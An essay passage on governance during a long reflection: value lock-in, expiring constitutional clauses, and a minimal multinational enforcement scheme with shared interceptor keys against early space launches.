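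In a comment on the post, OscarD says that people who favour rapid technological progress may see a short pause as leading to a very long or indefinite one. He thinks explaining the plan could therefore make it harder to win support for even the first month, though he does not recommend hiding it. One concession would be to raise the vote needed for each renewal, from a simple majority at first to two-thirds. That would give opponents a real guarantee, but 101 of the 300 delegates could eventually end the reflection.

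Jacob Watts doubts the comparison with escape velocity. Rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, so they have reason to use each period of power to gain a longer one. People who are reflecting may change their aims, and nothing guarantees that they will choose more reflection. He also says that adopting a constitution for a month, then for a year, and so on, looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. This is a serious difficulty, because the lengthening terms that let a reflection last also keep each set of rules in place for longer. A 40-year term is only a default if the people living under it can still end it early, but it is a lock-in if machines enforce it against everyone's wishes.

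### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill's paradox is that humanity needs a small lock-in to guard against a larger one. Without one, he expects that the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that values would probably converge much faster if central organisations could regulate competition. If Hanson is right, the small lock-in would bring about the larger one it was supposed to prevent.

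Constitutions have faced a smaller version of the paradox. Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. This rule protected something terrible, but Congress was able to ban the trade as soon as the rule expired. Article V also bars depriving any state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, and this rule has no end date. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish its democratic order or its protection of human dignity, but also allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution.

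Expiry dates limit the damage from fixing the wrong thing, as the 1808 clause shows, but they do not remove the paradox. Suppose the parties agree that every rule must expire after 20 years. If that requirement never expires, they have locked in at least one rule. If it does expire, a majority could then pass a permanent law. Some part has to stay fixed, though it can be very small, perhaps only a procedure for reconsidering everything else.

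Ending a ban on launches ten years too soon could lose people most of the reachable galaxies to whoever launched first, while keeping it ten years too long would lose them only a tiny fraction. It would therefore be safer for the ban to continue until the parties replaced it, as Intelsat's interim agreements did, and for only the enforcer's powers to have an expiry date. If the members failed to renew those powers, their own governments would go back to guarding the launch sites, and the ban would remain as a promise between them.

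### How little enforcement would be enough?

The argument for enforcement supports preventing clear defection and punishing preparations for it. It does not justify controlling what people believe, how they raise their children or how they use their own share of resources.

The weakest arrangement that would satisfy the enforcement requirement combines a short list of forbidden acts, mutual inspection of the few places where anyone could carry them out, and a joint power to stop an attempt before it succeeds. Guaranteeing every party a share would reduce the number of attempts. The enforcer would not need its own army, because the members could supply the force and keep it under joint control.

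Suppose nine countries each hold a key to the interceptors, and any five keys release them. If each country independently has a 10% chance of misjudging any given case, the group has about a one in 1,100 chance of attacking a permitted launch, and the same chance of failing to stop a forbidden one. A single country in control would misjudge one case in ten. Requiring all nine keys would almost never allow an unjustified attack, but would fail to stop about 61% of forbidden launches. The advantage of majority control shrinks if five of the nine countries are close allies, because they could then use the interceptors as they liked.

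This arrangement would work best while only a few governments and large companies could launch anything dangerous. If thousands of organisations could, each government would have to police its own territory more closely, perhaps by letting only licensed companies operate launchers. The members would also have to act early against any member that was gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because the keys could not restrain it once it had that advantage.

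The enforcement body would not be a world government by Weber's definition, since its members would keep their armies and could use them for other purposes without its permission. It might be one on Assadi's view, because it would enforce its decisions directly. Whatever it was called, the interceptors would stop the ship of a church that wanted to settle Tau Ceti, even if the church had signed no agreement and threatened nobody.
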